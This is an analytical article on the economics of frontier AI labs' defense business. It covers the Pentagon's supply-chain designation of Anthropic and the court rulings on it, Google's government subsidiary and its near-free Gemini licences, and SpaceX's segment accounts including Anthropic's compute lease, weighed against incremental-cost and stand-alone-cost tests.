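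Much of the disagreement is over whether existing law is a sufficient safeguard. On surveillance, the Pentagon soon made some concessions to OpenAI, whose revised terms cover data bought from brokers. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, which Anthropic refused to do.

The worry about dependence is a good reason for the military to use several suppliers, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because OpenAI also operates and updates the safeguards around its models in classified work. The Pentagon could reply that it trusted OpenAI not to use that control against it, but no longer trusted Anthropic after the Maduro episode.

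### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In the federal court for the Northern District of California, it challenged the president's order and a designation under a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. A judge suspended both in late March, and on August 27 the court set the designation aside. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the court found the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights.

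The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. On September 25 a panel of that court upheld it 2–1. The majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition depends on what the company does.

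The D.C. Circuit also rejected the free-speech claim. It agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Anthropic had also complained that it got no advance notice, but the majority called any such error harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change the Pentagon's decision.

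Judge Henderson, dissenting, noted that the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion. Openly enforcing a restriction in a contract is not deliberate subversion. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA made a similar complaint about the uncertainty contractors now face.

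Both rulings can stand. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute, so one designation is void while the other keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.

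The court had apparently not decided on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

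### What Claude Gov shares with the public models

Since June 2025 Anthropic has offered a family of models, Claude Gov, only to US national security agencies. It said these models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at reading intelligence and defense documents. They are also stronger in the languages and kinds of cybersecurity data that matter to those agencies. Anthropic said it had put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

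That description suggests the models are ordinary Claude models with extra training, though Anthropic has not published how it makes them. If so, the main training run is a shared cost, as it would be for a military variant of OpenAI's models. The defense line's own costs also include security approvals and the engineers who install and support the models on classified networks. Anthropic had already spent much of this money by March 2026 and could not get it back when the Pentagon left. In Sidak's view, it still counts toward the line's incremental cost.

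Sharing a model saves the military the price of a training run, but each new version also brings Anthropic's decisions about Claude to the military. That influence was central to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon could avoid such changes by keeping an old version, but the court said the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

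The economy of scope and the supposed security risk therefore have the same origin. Buying from a different lab would only change which company influences the models' training, so a military that wanted current models without any outside influence would have to train its own and pay the full stand-alone cost.

### About 1% of revenue

In declarations the company filed in court in March 2026, Anthropic's executives said they had expected recurring public-sector revenue to exceed $500 million that year. They said more than $150 million of that disappeared at once.

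These figures are a rough guide to the size of Anthropic's defense business. The $500 million public-sector total includes civilian agencies, which the president had also told to stop using Claude, so the defense business was probably smaller than that. But the total may leave out some military use that Anthropic sold through contractors.

The table compares the sums with Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Particle News puts it at roughly $14 billion in February 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion at the end of October.

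| Annual government revenue | Share of February run rate | Share of October run rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (prototype ceiling spread over two years) | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| $150 million (lost at once) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| $500 million (whole public sector, as expected for 2026) | 3.6% | 0.6% |

The October column is hypothetical, because most of the Pentagon's business had gone by then. It shows how small a share public-sector revenue would have become if it had survived at the size Anthropic expected. The $500 million was a forecast for the year, so comparing it with February's run rate makes the public sector look larger than it was at the time. On any of these measures, military revenue could have paid for only a small part of Anthropic's training.

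### Why Anthropic feared losing billions

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cost the company multiple billions of dollars across its whole business in 2026. Even $2 billion would be four times the revenue Anthropic expected from the entire public sector.

Contractors were the most exposed customers. When Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, he said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. A firm that sells radios to the Army and also runs a large civilian business would have to give up Claude everywhere under Hegseth's reading, but only in its Pentagon work under Anthropic's.

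Even on the narrower reading, the firm would have to separate the employees and software that touch military work from those that don't, and it could easily decide that dropping Claude was cheaper. A contractor with $1 billion in military sales and a $5 million bill for Claude has far more to lose from a compliance mistake than from switching to another model. The Pentagon did not want to sort permitted uses from forbidden ones either, and the D.C. Circuit accepted its choice of a "clean break" over a "granular inquiry" into what each prime contractor did with Claude.

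Banks and drug companies also hesitated, according to the declarations, although most of their work has nothing to do with weapons. Federal regulators supervise banks and federal health programs buy medicines, so both industries have reason to avoid a quarrel with the government. Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts, Nolan reports. A contract that the customer can cancel at any time is worth less to Anthropic, even though the customer may keep paying.

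The declarations deserve some skepticism because Anthropic wrote them to persuade a judge that it would suffer serious harm unless the court stepped in. The judge suspended part of the government's action within weeks, and the worst case was never fully tested.

The threat to commercial sales came from a penalty. If the Pentagon had simply let its contracts expire and bought from OpenAI, banks would have had little reason to worry. A lab that never sold to the military might not have faced the designation at all, since the Pentagon's complaint was that Claude was already inside its systems. The case is therefore better evidence of the risks of falling out with the military once work has begun than of the risks of staying out of military work.

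This complicates the incremental cost test. If keeping the Pentagon content protects billions in commercial sales, a lab may have good reason to run its defense business at a loss. That business would fail the test, but commercial customers would not necessarily be worse off, because the sales it protected would help pay for shared training. Consumers created an opposing incentive in March 2026, when many started using Claude.

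### What the revenue figures can and cannot show

Anthropic's sales kept growing after the break. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Quarterly figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation.

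An annual loss of $150 million is about $38 million a quarter, or 0.3% of second-quarter revenue, which is too small to detect in a total that grew by almost $7 billion in three months. A loss of $3 billion over the nine months could also have gone unnoticed, because outsiders would have had no way of knowing that revenue would have been about $36 billion without the dispute.

Net revenue retention, another measure of customer loyalty, has the same weakness. Rijo reports that Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. With growth like that, a company could lose many customers with little effect on the figure. The measure also leaves out any bank that was about to sign its first contract in March and decided to wait.

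Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The Pentagon dispute may have contributed, but so may the export restrictions that the Commerce Department put on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. The company disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. Even without these problems, few businesses could keep up the second quarter's pace.

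Anthropic was also so short of computing capacity that it rented some from SpaceX. A company that can't meet demand loses less when a customer leaves, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Each departing customer could have let it rent a little less short-term capacity. Losing the Pentagon's own workloads would help less, because Anthropic could not simply reassign machines in a classified data center to chatbot users.

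The prospectus's main breakdown of revenue is by method of payment, so it does not settle the matter. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and the rest came from subscriptions. An intelligence agency and a software startup that both pay by usage fall into the same category.

Accounting rules did not require Anthropic to say more, because a single customer would have had to pay it $3.3 billion in nine months to reach the 10% threshold. On the dispute, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". Reuters quoted the passage, which gives no amount, in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Lawyers draft such warnings to cover anything that might go wrong,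 so this one is not evidence that Anthropic had lost a material sum.

### Who paid for the defense line

Anthropic's finances make the cross-subsidy tests harder to pass than OpenAI's do. OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, while Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $1.26 billion, or less than four cents per dollar of revenue.

Commercial customers would have paid more than their stand-alone cost only if the defense line had lost more than that $1.26 billion. This is very unlikely, because the line's revenue was supposed to be around $500 million for the whole year, even with all civilian agencies included. On these figures, subscribers and businesses were not paying for the military work.

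The margin depends on the accounting, however. Third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $0.7 billion over the nine months. Only the incremental cost test would then remain, and it requires the cost of serving the Pentagon, which the March figures do not include. The break showed roughly how much revenue Anthropic lost, but not how much it saved by no longer serving the Pentagon, because its total spending was growing too fast for the saving to be visible.

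Investors bear whatever the dispute cost Anthropic in profit, but they have little power to prevent another one. Those who bought shares in November could not make the company accept the Pentagon's terms. The founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

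### Replacing Claude

After the designation, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models to the military at "nominal cost" during the transition, with continued support from its engineers, for as long as the government allowed. That price would almost certainly fail the incremental cost test, because running the models and supporting their users takes chips and staff. If the Pentagon accepted, the rest of the company and its investors covered the difference.

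Six months of service to customers who had been expected to pay $150 million a year would have been worth $75 million at normal prices, or only about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the second and third quarters. In return, Anthropic could say that it had not left soldiers without a tool they relied on. That had some value in court and with other customers, particularly because the Pentagon's central accusation was that the company might cut off its software.

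The Pentagon needed more than the 180 days to move off Anthropic's models. In mid-June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). On September 10, a week after the period ended, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven system had switched "months ago".

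In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Michael had led the fight against Anthropic and was hardly a neutral judge. Another US official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents or use the tools in email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

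Michael also conceded that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute. Moving off it took more than six months, despite a direct order from senior leadership and several rival labs eager for the work. During that time Anthropic could in principle have charged a high price, because the military had no quick alternative, but it offered a nominal price. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers on its classified networks, it can switch between them much more easily, which lowers the most that any of them can charge. It would therefore be harder for a lab to recover a large share of its training costs from the military than it was when Claude was the only frontier model on those networks.

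## Google: a government subsidiary, near-free licences and a shared model

Google sells AI to the US military through Google Public Sector, a subsidiary it set up in 2022. The subsidiary has its own contracts, salespeople and board, but it sells the same family of Gemini models as the rest of Google. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report the subsidiary's revenue separately.

Google is also very profitable, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. When it offered federal agencies a year of Gemini for $0.47 each, its other businesses, mainly advertising, could cover the loss without outside investors.

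### A separate company that sells the parent's products

Google Public Sector is a subsidiary of Google LLC that sells to US federal, state and local governments, and to schools and universities. Google Cloud's chief executive said it would have its own staff for sales, engineering support, compliance and security operations (Kurian, 2022, *Introducing Google Public Sector*). Almost everything it sells comes from its parent, including the Gemini models, the data centers, the AI chips Google designs and the Workspace office software.

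Some of the subsidiary's people have also had jobs elsewhere in the group. Its first head was running the office of Google Cloud's chief technology officer, and Kurian's list of its leaders included Google Cloud's head of information security. The Council on Foreign Relations profile *Joshua Marcuse* describes a director who handles the subsidiary's board and also advises CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund. An outsider would need to know how such people divide their time to work out the subsidiary's real payroll.

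Three of the first board's six members were retired generals, according to Government Technology's *Google Public Sector Appoints Its First Board of Directors*. The others were a former Air Force secretary, a former head of the CIA's science and technology directorate, and a former governor of Montana. Karen Dahut, the subsidiary's chief executive, called the board a "feedback channel" for learning what customers need. That role is to advise on products, and Google has not said that the board helps set what the subsidiary pays its parent.

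That transfer price largely determines whether the subsidiary makes money. Suppose the subsidiary collects $100 for cloud services and spends $20 on its own staff. If Google charges it $70 for the services, it earns $10, and if Google charges $90, it loses $10. Google has not published the price.

Even full accounts for the subsidiary would not separate defense work from its other business. In 2022 its customers included the Air Force and the State of Wisconsin, which used Google's cloud for a virtual career center. The accounts would also leave out sales to foreign armed forces, because the subsidiary serves only the US public sector.

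Alphabet reports three segments: Google Services, which includes search, advertising and YouTube; Google Cloud; and Other Bets, a group of smaller ventures. Google Cloud includes the subsidiary's sales and had revenue of about $59 billion in 2025. Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of that came from governments. Under the 10% rule, it would have to report federal sales only if they reached about $40 billion, or two-thirds of Google Cloud's revenue.

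Alphabet also keeps the cost of developing its general AI models out of all three segments and reports it under "Alphabet-level activities". Google Cloud's reported profit therefore leaves out most of the cost of training Gemini. This treatment is consistent with the incremental cost test, since Google would almost certainly have trained Gemini for its search engine and consumer apps anyway. But it means a profit at Google Cloud doesn't show that cloud customers, military or civilian, helped pay for the model.

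### From Project Maven to classified networks

Google's employees have objected to military work for years. In 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published AI principles pledging not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

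When Kurian announced the subsidiary four years later, he said it would follow Google's "existing principles", which then included the weapons pledge. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, which widened what Google Public Sector could sell. Being a separate legal entity did not keep the limit in place for the subsidiary, because the parent company sets the policy.

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight firms, including Google. Google went ahead even though hundreds of its employees had signed open letters earlier that year asking it to adopt limits like Anthropic's or to refuse classified work.

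The subsidiary does little to address these employees' objection. Engineers had to build something for the Pentagon under Project Maven, and they could refuse. Now an engineer who improves Gemini for students also improves the model that the military uses. Employees can avoid military sales by not working for Google Public Sector, but those who train Gemini can't keep their work from the military. Google could give them that choice by training a separate model for the military, which would require another training run.

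### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's largest known use of Gemini is on its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched the platform on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first product (War Department, 2025). Gemini for Government combines Gemini models with document search and tools for building AI agents. More than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use the platform.

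The Pentagon promoted the platform hard. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on launch day a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on employees' computers, and people in one Army office wondered whether they had been hacked. Hegseth told all personnel to start using the platform immediately.

According to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million daily users by mid-June 2026. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had counted 1.7 million unique users since launch by the end of August. The "daily" figure is therefore doubtful, since nearly all of those users are unlikely to have logged in every day. If the June figure also counted total users since launch, neither number shows how much computing the military uses.

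Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that the company would join, but ChatGPT Mil arrived only on August 31, together with Grok for Government, which Starshield AI sells. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude until its dispute with Anthropic.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three products are cleared for sensitive unclassified data (Impact Level 5). They are used mostly for routine work. ChatGPT Mil, for example, helps with planning, policy, logistics and administration.

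Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published what the military pays for Gemini on GenAI.mil. At least some military use of AI is metered. The Army reinstated limits on tokens, the fragments of text AI companies use to measure usage, after troops used up their allowances faster than expected (Hale (2026), in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*).

### What can cross the boundary

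ChatGPT Mil and Gemini for Government are isolated deployments, in which a copy of the model runs in an environment closed to the developer's ordinary systems. Google trains Gemini as usual and then installs the finished model there. Answering questions does not change the model's weights, so users' conversations would affect Gemini only if Google collected the text and used it in later training.

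Safeguards on GenAI.mil prevent Google from training its public models on the Pentagon's information, while regular updates can add new models to the platform, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. OpenAI likewise doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Mil. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, drafted a similar rule for AI contracts. It would bar a contractor from using government data to improve a model for any other customer or for any commercial purpose (Holland & Knight, 2026).

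Technology therefore moves mainly from commercial products to defense work. Money and experience can still move the other way. Even under a ban on reusing data, it would be hard to stop engineers from using what they remember. The 2025 prototype agreements go further by letting the Pentagon share datasets for testing.

Isolation also affects how easily anyone can measure the cost of military use. Gemini for Government runs on what Google Cloud (2025) calls its "commercial cloud", in an environment authorized for Impact Level 5. It can check answers against Google Search, so it is not cut off from the outside world. If Google can move the same chips between government and business customers, the cost of military use depends on how busy the chips are and what Google could have earned by using them for something else.

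A classified network is more strictly isolated. It has no connection to the public internet, so staff have to bring updates in through a controlled transfer. Its machines serve no other customers, so their whole cost, including idle time, belongs to the defense line. Stronger isolation raises the defense line's costs but makes them much easier to identify.

### Licences for less than a dollar

In 2025, GSA arranged for federal agencies to buy AI at nominal prices through OneGov, a program for negotiating on behalf of the whole government. GSA (2025) announced OpenAI's offer on August 6, and Anthropic, Google and xAI made offers within two months. The table compares the original terms with those GSA listed in *Buy SI* in late November 2026 ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI).

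| Company | Price per agency in 2025 | Original term | Offer in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | One year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | Up to one year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | One year | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | Until March 2027 | Unchanged |

The price covered the agency however many people used the product. Google's offer came with 1,000 licences, and an agency could add more users for nothing, according to Khalsa (2026), in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a post from Google's reseller Carahsoft. Google also included free training and free setup of a secure cloud environment. (Another GSA list, GSA's *OneGov IT*, gives OpenAI's price as $1 per user instead of per agency. That would still be far below the normal price.)

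The Pentagon was eligible, at least for Google's and xAI's offers. GSA lists both as open to "all federal" agencies, but describes a set of Amazon cloud credits as for "federal civilian agencies". Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025) reported that the xAI agreement included a path to the Pentagon's Impact Levels. According to Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, Google was willing to match its Gemini discount on other contracts, so an agency that preferred to buy through one of those might have got the same discount.

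It is less clear whether the Pentagon used the $0.47 offer for GenAI.mil. One hint is GSA's statement that its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The government has only a little over 2 million civilian employees outside the Postal Service, so GSA must be counting military personnel or counting people again when they get a second product.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to charging for usage. OpenAI's replacement agreement took effect in October 2026 and runs for 27 months. Anthropic's has no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA announced the Anthropic agreement while the Pentagon was still excluding the company, so the discount is of little use to the military for now.

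Google has kept the nominal price. In August, Carahsoft told agencies that the offer would expire "strictly" on September 30, but Google extended it in September and again in November, to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

### What the licences cost to supply

None of the four companies has published what it costs to serve a government user, but a rough range is enough to apply the incremental cost test.

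OpenAI spent $7.5 billion delivering its services in 2025, which would be $7.50 per person for a billion users. It had fewer users than that, so $10 a year is a reasonable low estimate of the cost of serving one person. At one cent per answer, an office worker who asks ten questions on each of 250 working days would cost $25 a year. GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, which is $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees. If that figure reflects list prices and half of the list price is cost, a high estimate for serving one employee is $200.

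| Assumed cost per user per year | Agency with 1,000 users | 1.7 million users, as on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,000 | $17 million |
| $25 | $25,000 | $43 million |
| $200 | $200,000 | $340 million |

An agency with 1,000 users paid Google $0.47. Even on the low estimate, answering its questions cost more than 20,000 times that. At one cent an answer, $0.47 would cover 47 questions a year for the entire agency. The free setup adds to the shortfall, since $0.47 buys about seven seconds of work from an engineer who costs $500,000 a year. The offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fall short of costs just as clearly.

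Whether Google's part of GenAI.mil passes the test depends on which contract pays for it. If the Pentagon got Gemini for $0.47, Google's part fails as badly as the civilian licences do. If the money came from Google's prototype agreement, it could average at most $100 million a year, which would cover the low and middle estimates but not the high one. All three estimates probably overstate Google's current cost, because many of the 1.7 million people may have logged in only once and some now use ChatGPT or Grok.

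Faulhaber's tests also require checking products in combination, which could help Google. An agency that starts with nearly free Gemini may later buy Workspace or cloud computing, which Google sells to the government at a 20% discount. Khalsa reports promotional Workspace prices of $176.64 to $257.40 per user per year, and says the Department of Transportation chose Workspace for more than 70,000 employees. At those prices, 70,000 licences would bring in $12 million to $18 million a year. If Gemini helps win a few contracts of that size, the federal business as a whole could cover its incremental cost even though the Gemini licences do not.

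Any remaining shortfall is small for Alphabet. The highest estimate in the table is less than 0.1% of its 2025 revenue. Because the company is so profitable, the loss most likely reduces shareholders' profits without raising prices for advertisers or subscribers.

### Subsidy, introductory offer or predatory pricing

A company might sell below cost because it is willing to subsidise the customer, expects to earn the money back later, or wants to drive rivals out of the market. All three look the same in the first year and differ in what happens afterwards.

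The offers from OpenAI and Anthropic look most like introductory pricing. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the tools before committing to a lengthy purchase, and that charging for usage was the next logical step. On this reading, the first-year loss is a cost of winning the customer, and the licences pass the test if revenue covers cost over the whole relationship. A company that lost $25 on a user in the first year would have to earn about $11 a year above its costs on that user to recover the loss over the 27 months of OpenAI's new agreement.

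That may not be possible at the new prices. In 2025, OpenAI spent 57 cents delivering its services for every dollar of revenue. If the same ratio applied to usage sold at the normal price, a dollar's worth of usage sold at half price would bring in 50 cents and cost 57, so OpenAI would keep losing money. At Anthropic's smaller discount, a company with the same costs would make three cents. Actual margins on usage are probably better, because OpenAI's costs include serving people who pay nothing, and the cost of running a model of a given quality tends to fall over time.

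Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, expects the government to pay more later. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Tillipman argues that employees build habits and projects around a tool, so leaving it is painful even when there is no technical barrier. Tillipman predicted that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". US procurement rules contain a similar warning about suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract.

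So far the government has kept more leverage than Tillipman predicted. The replacements from OpenAI and Anthropic have large discounts, long terms and no minimum purchase. Under Google's terms, agencies must renew at a per-user price once the promotion ends, but Google has postponed the end date twice. Employees who don't want to lose one chatbot can often get another through the same program, and Pentagon staff can now switch between three on a single platform. The government's leverage will face a harder test when the discounts expire in December 2028 and January 2029.

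Predatory pricing works only if a company outlasts its rivals and then charges enough to recover its losses. US antitrust law therefore requires a plaintiff to show both a price below cost and a realistic prospect of recovering the money. The OneGov prices clearly meet the first condition. The second is much harder to show, because four well-funded companies made nearly the same offer within two months, and none could expect the other three to give up.

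Smaller firms have a better case for complaint. *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell) describes a protest filed with the Government Accountability Office on August 15, 2025 by Ask Sage, which sells government users a platform for working with AI models. A company like Ask Sage has to pay for the models it offers, so it can't match a price of $1. If such intermediaries left the market, agencies would lose an easy way to switch between models, and the labs could raise prices more easily, though they would still have to compete with one another.

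For Google, the evidence so far fits a continuing subsidy better than the other two readings. Google has supplied Gemini to civilian agencies for more than a year at a price that covers almost none of the cost, and unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it has not yet begun charging for usage. It may still plan to recover the money through renewals or cloud contracts. The price it sets after February 28, 2027 will be the first real evidence of whether it does.

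## SpaceX and Meta: consumer technology adapted for the military

SpaceX and Meta both spent heavily on consumer products before adapting the technology for armed forces. SpaceX built Starlink, a satellite internet service used mostly by households, and drew on that experience to build Starshield, a network for the US government. Meta spent a decade developing headsets for consumers and now works with the defense company Anduril on headsets for soldiers.

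SpaceX also owns a frontier lab, xAI, which it absorbed in February 2026. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and had bought X, formerly Twitter, the year before. SpaceX has to disclose its federal revenue because more than 10% of its total revenue comes from the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet publish no such figure. Even so, an outsider can't work out what SpaceX earns on defense work.

### Starlink's income and the AI losses

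SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the company went public in June, divides the business into three segments. Space covers rockets and spacecraft, Connectivity is mostly Starlink, and AI includes Grok, X and the data centers. The table gives each segment's 2025 results in millions of dollars.

| Segment | Revenue | Operating income | Capital spending |
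|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4,086 | −657 | 3,832 |
| Connectivity | 11,387 | 4,423 | 4,178 |
| AI | 3,201 | −6,355 | 12,727 |
| Total | 18,674 | −2,589 | 20,737 |

Space and AI together lost $7.0 billion. In the combined accounts, Connectivity's satellite income offset 63% of those losses, including part of the AI losses, which left an operating loss of $2.6 billion.

But SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025. It later restated its accounts to include xAI and X because Elon Musk controlled all three companies. At the time, the AI businesses had their own investors and lenders, and the money they raised from loans and similar financing rose by $16 billion that year. The combined accounts are therefore not evidence that Starlink's customers were paying for Grok.

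Operating income also leaves out most of what SpaceX spent on new data centers, because accountants spread that cost over later years as depreciation. Subtracting each segment's capital spending from its adjusted earnings before depreciation gives a rough measure of the cash it produced. On that measure, Connectivity had a surplus of $3.0 billion, while Space had a shortfall of $3.2 billion and AI one of $14.0 billion. Starlink's surplus would have covered about a fifth of the AI shortfall if none of it had gone to rockets. Investors and lenders, who provided $26 billion in net financing that year, covered most of the rest.

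The merger did let one business support another. In March 2026, SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan and used it to repay debts of X and xAI, including notes on which xAI paid 12.5% interest. The new loan's interest rate was at most 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate. SpaceX then had to use money from its share offering to repay the loan within six months, so new shareholders in effect paid off old debts of X and xAI. None of this affects the AI segment's operating income, which excludes interest. Some SpaceX investors had already called the acquisitions bailouts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO*.

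The stand-alone cost test addresses a separate question, whether Starlink's customers pay too much. A stand-alone Starlink would still need rockets. If it had to bear all $3.0 billion that SpaceX spent in 2025 developing Starship, its next rocket, its costs would have been about $10.0 billion, which is $1.4 billion less than the $11.4 billion customers paid. But a stand-alone firm would also have to provide a return to the investors who paid for thousands of satellites, and a 7% return on $20 billion of capital would use up the whole difference. It is therefore unclear from the accounts whether Starlink passes the test, and its 39% operating margin is weaker evidence of overcharging than it looks.

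### Anthropic's rent

The AI segment's losses shrank quickly in 2026. The next table shows its operating income in billions of dollars, using figures from the prospectus, Fortune (2026) for the second quarter, and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) for the third.

| Period | Connectivity | Space and AI together | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.42 | −7.01 | −2.59 |
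| First quarter of 2026 | 1.19 | −3.13 | −1.94 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.66 | −1.80 | −0.14 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.37 | +0.42 | +2.79 |

By the third quarter, SpaceX's other two segments combined no longer had an operating loss for Starlink to offset. AI revenue had nearly tripled in three months to $7.56 billion, largely because SpaceX was renting computing capacity to other companies, including rivals.

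Anthropic is the biggest known tenant. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips, with a lower rate in May and June 2026. After the first three months, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors that this lets it take the capacity back for its own projects.

At the full rate, Anthropic owed $3.75 billion for the third quarter. That was half of the AI segment's revenue and 22% of Anthropic's revenue. It was also more than SpaceX's operating profit of $2.79 billion, so SpaceX would probably have made an operating loss without Anthropic or a replacement customer.

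*Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) names SpaceX among the firms that agreed in May to put their AI on the military's classified networks. About 22 cents of every dollar Anthropic took in that summer went to SpaceX. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in March to protest OpenAI's Pentagon deal was therefore soon indirectly paying a Pentagon supplier.

Anthropic's lease payment to SpaceX shows a limit of separating consumer and defense work inside a single lab. Even if Anthropic kept perfectly separate books, or had no defense business at all, its subscribers would still be helping to finance a competitor that has one. The payment isn't a cross-subsidy as economists define it, because it passes between two firms and Anthropic gets computing in return. SpaceX can spend only its profit from the lease on other things, and it has not published that profit.

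SpaceX's second-quarter report attributed 19.5% of revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* took to be Anthropic. That share is about $1.5 billion, which is consistent with SiliconANGLE's (2026) report that new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion during the quarter.

SpaceX still needs outside money to grow. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, seven times its operating profit, and planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth. SpaceX also says it can move planned spending between segments as its priorities change. The segments are a way of reporting results and don't stop one business from funding another.

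### Why nobody outside can calculate the defense margin

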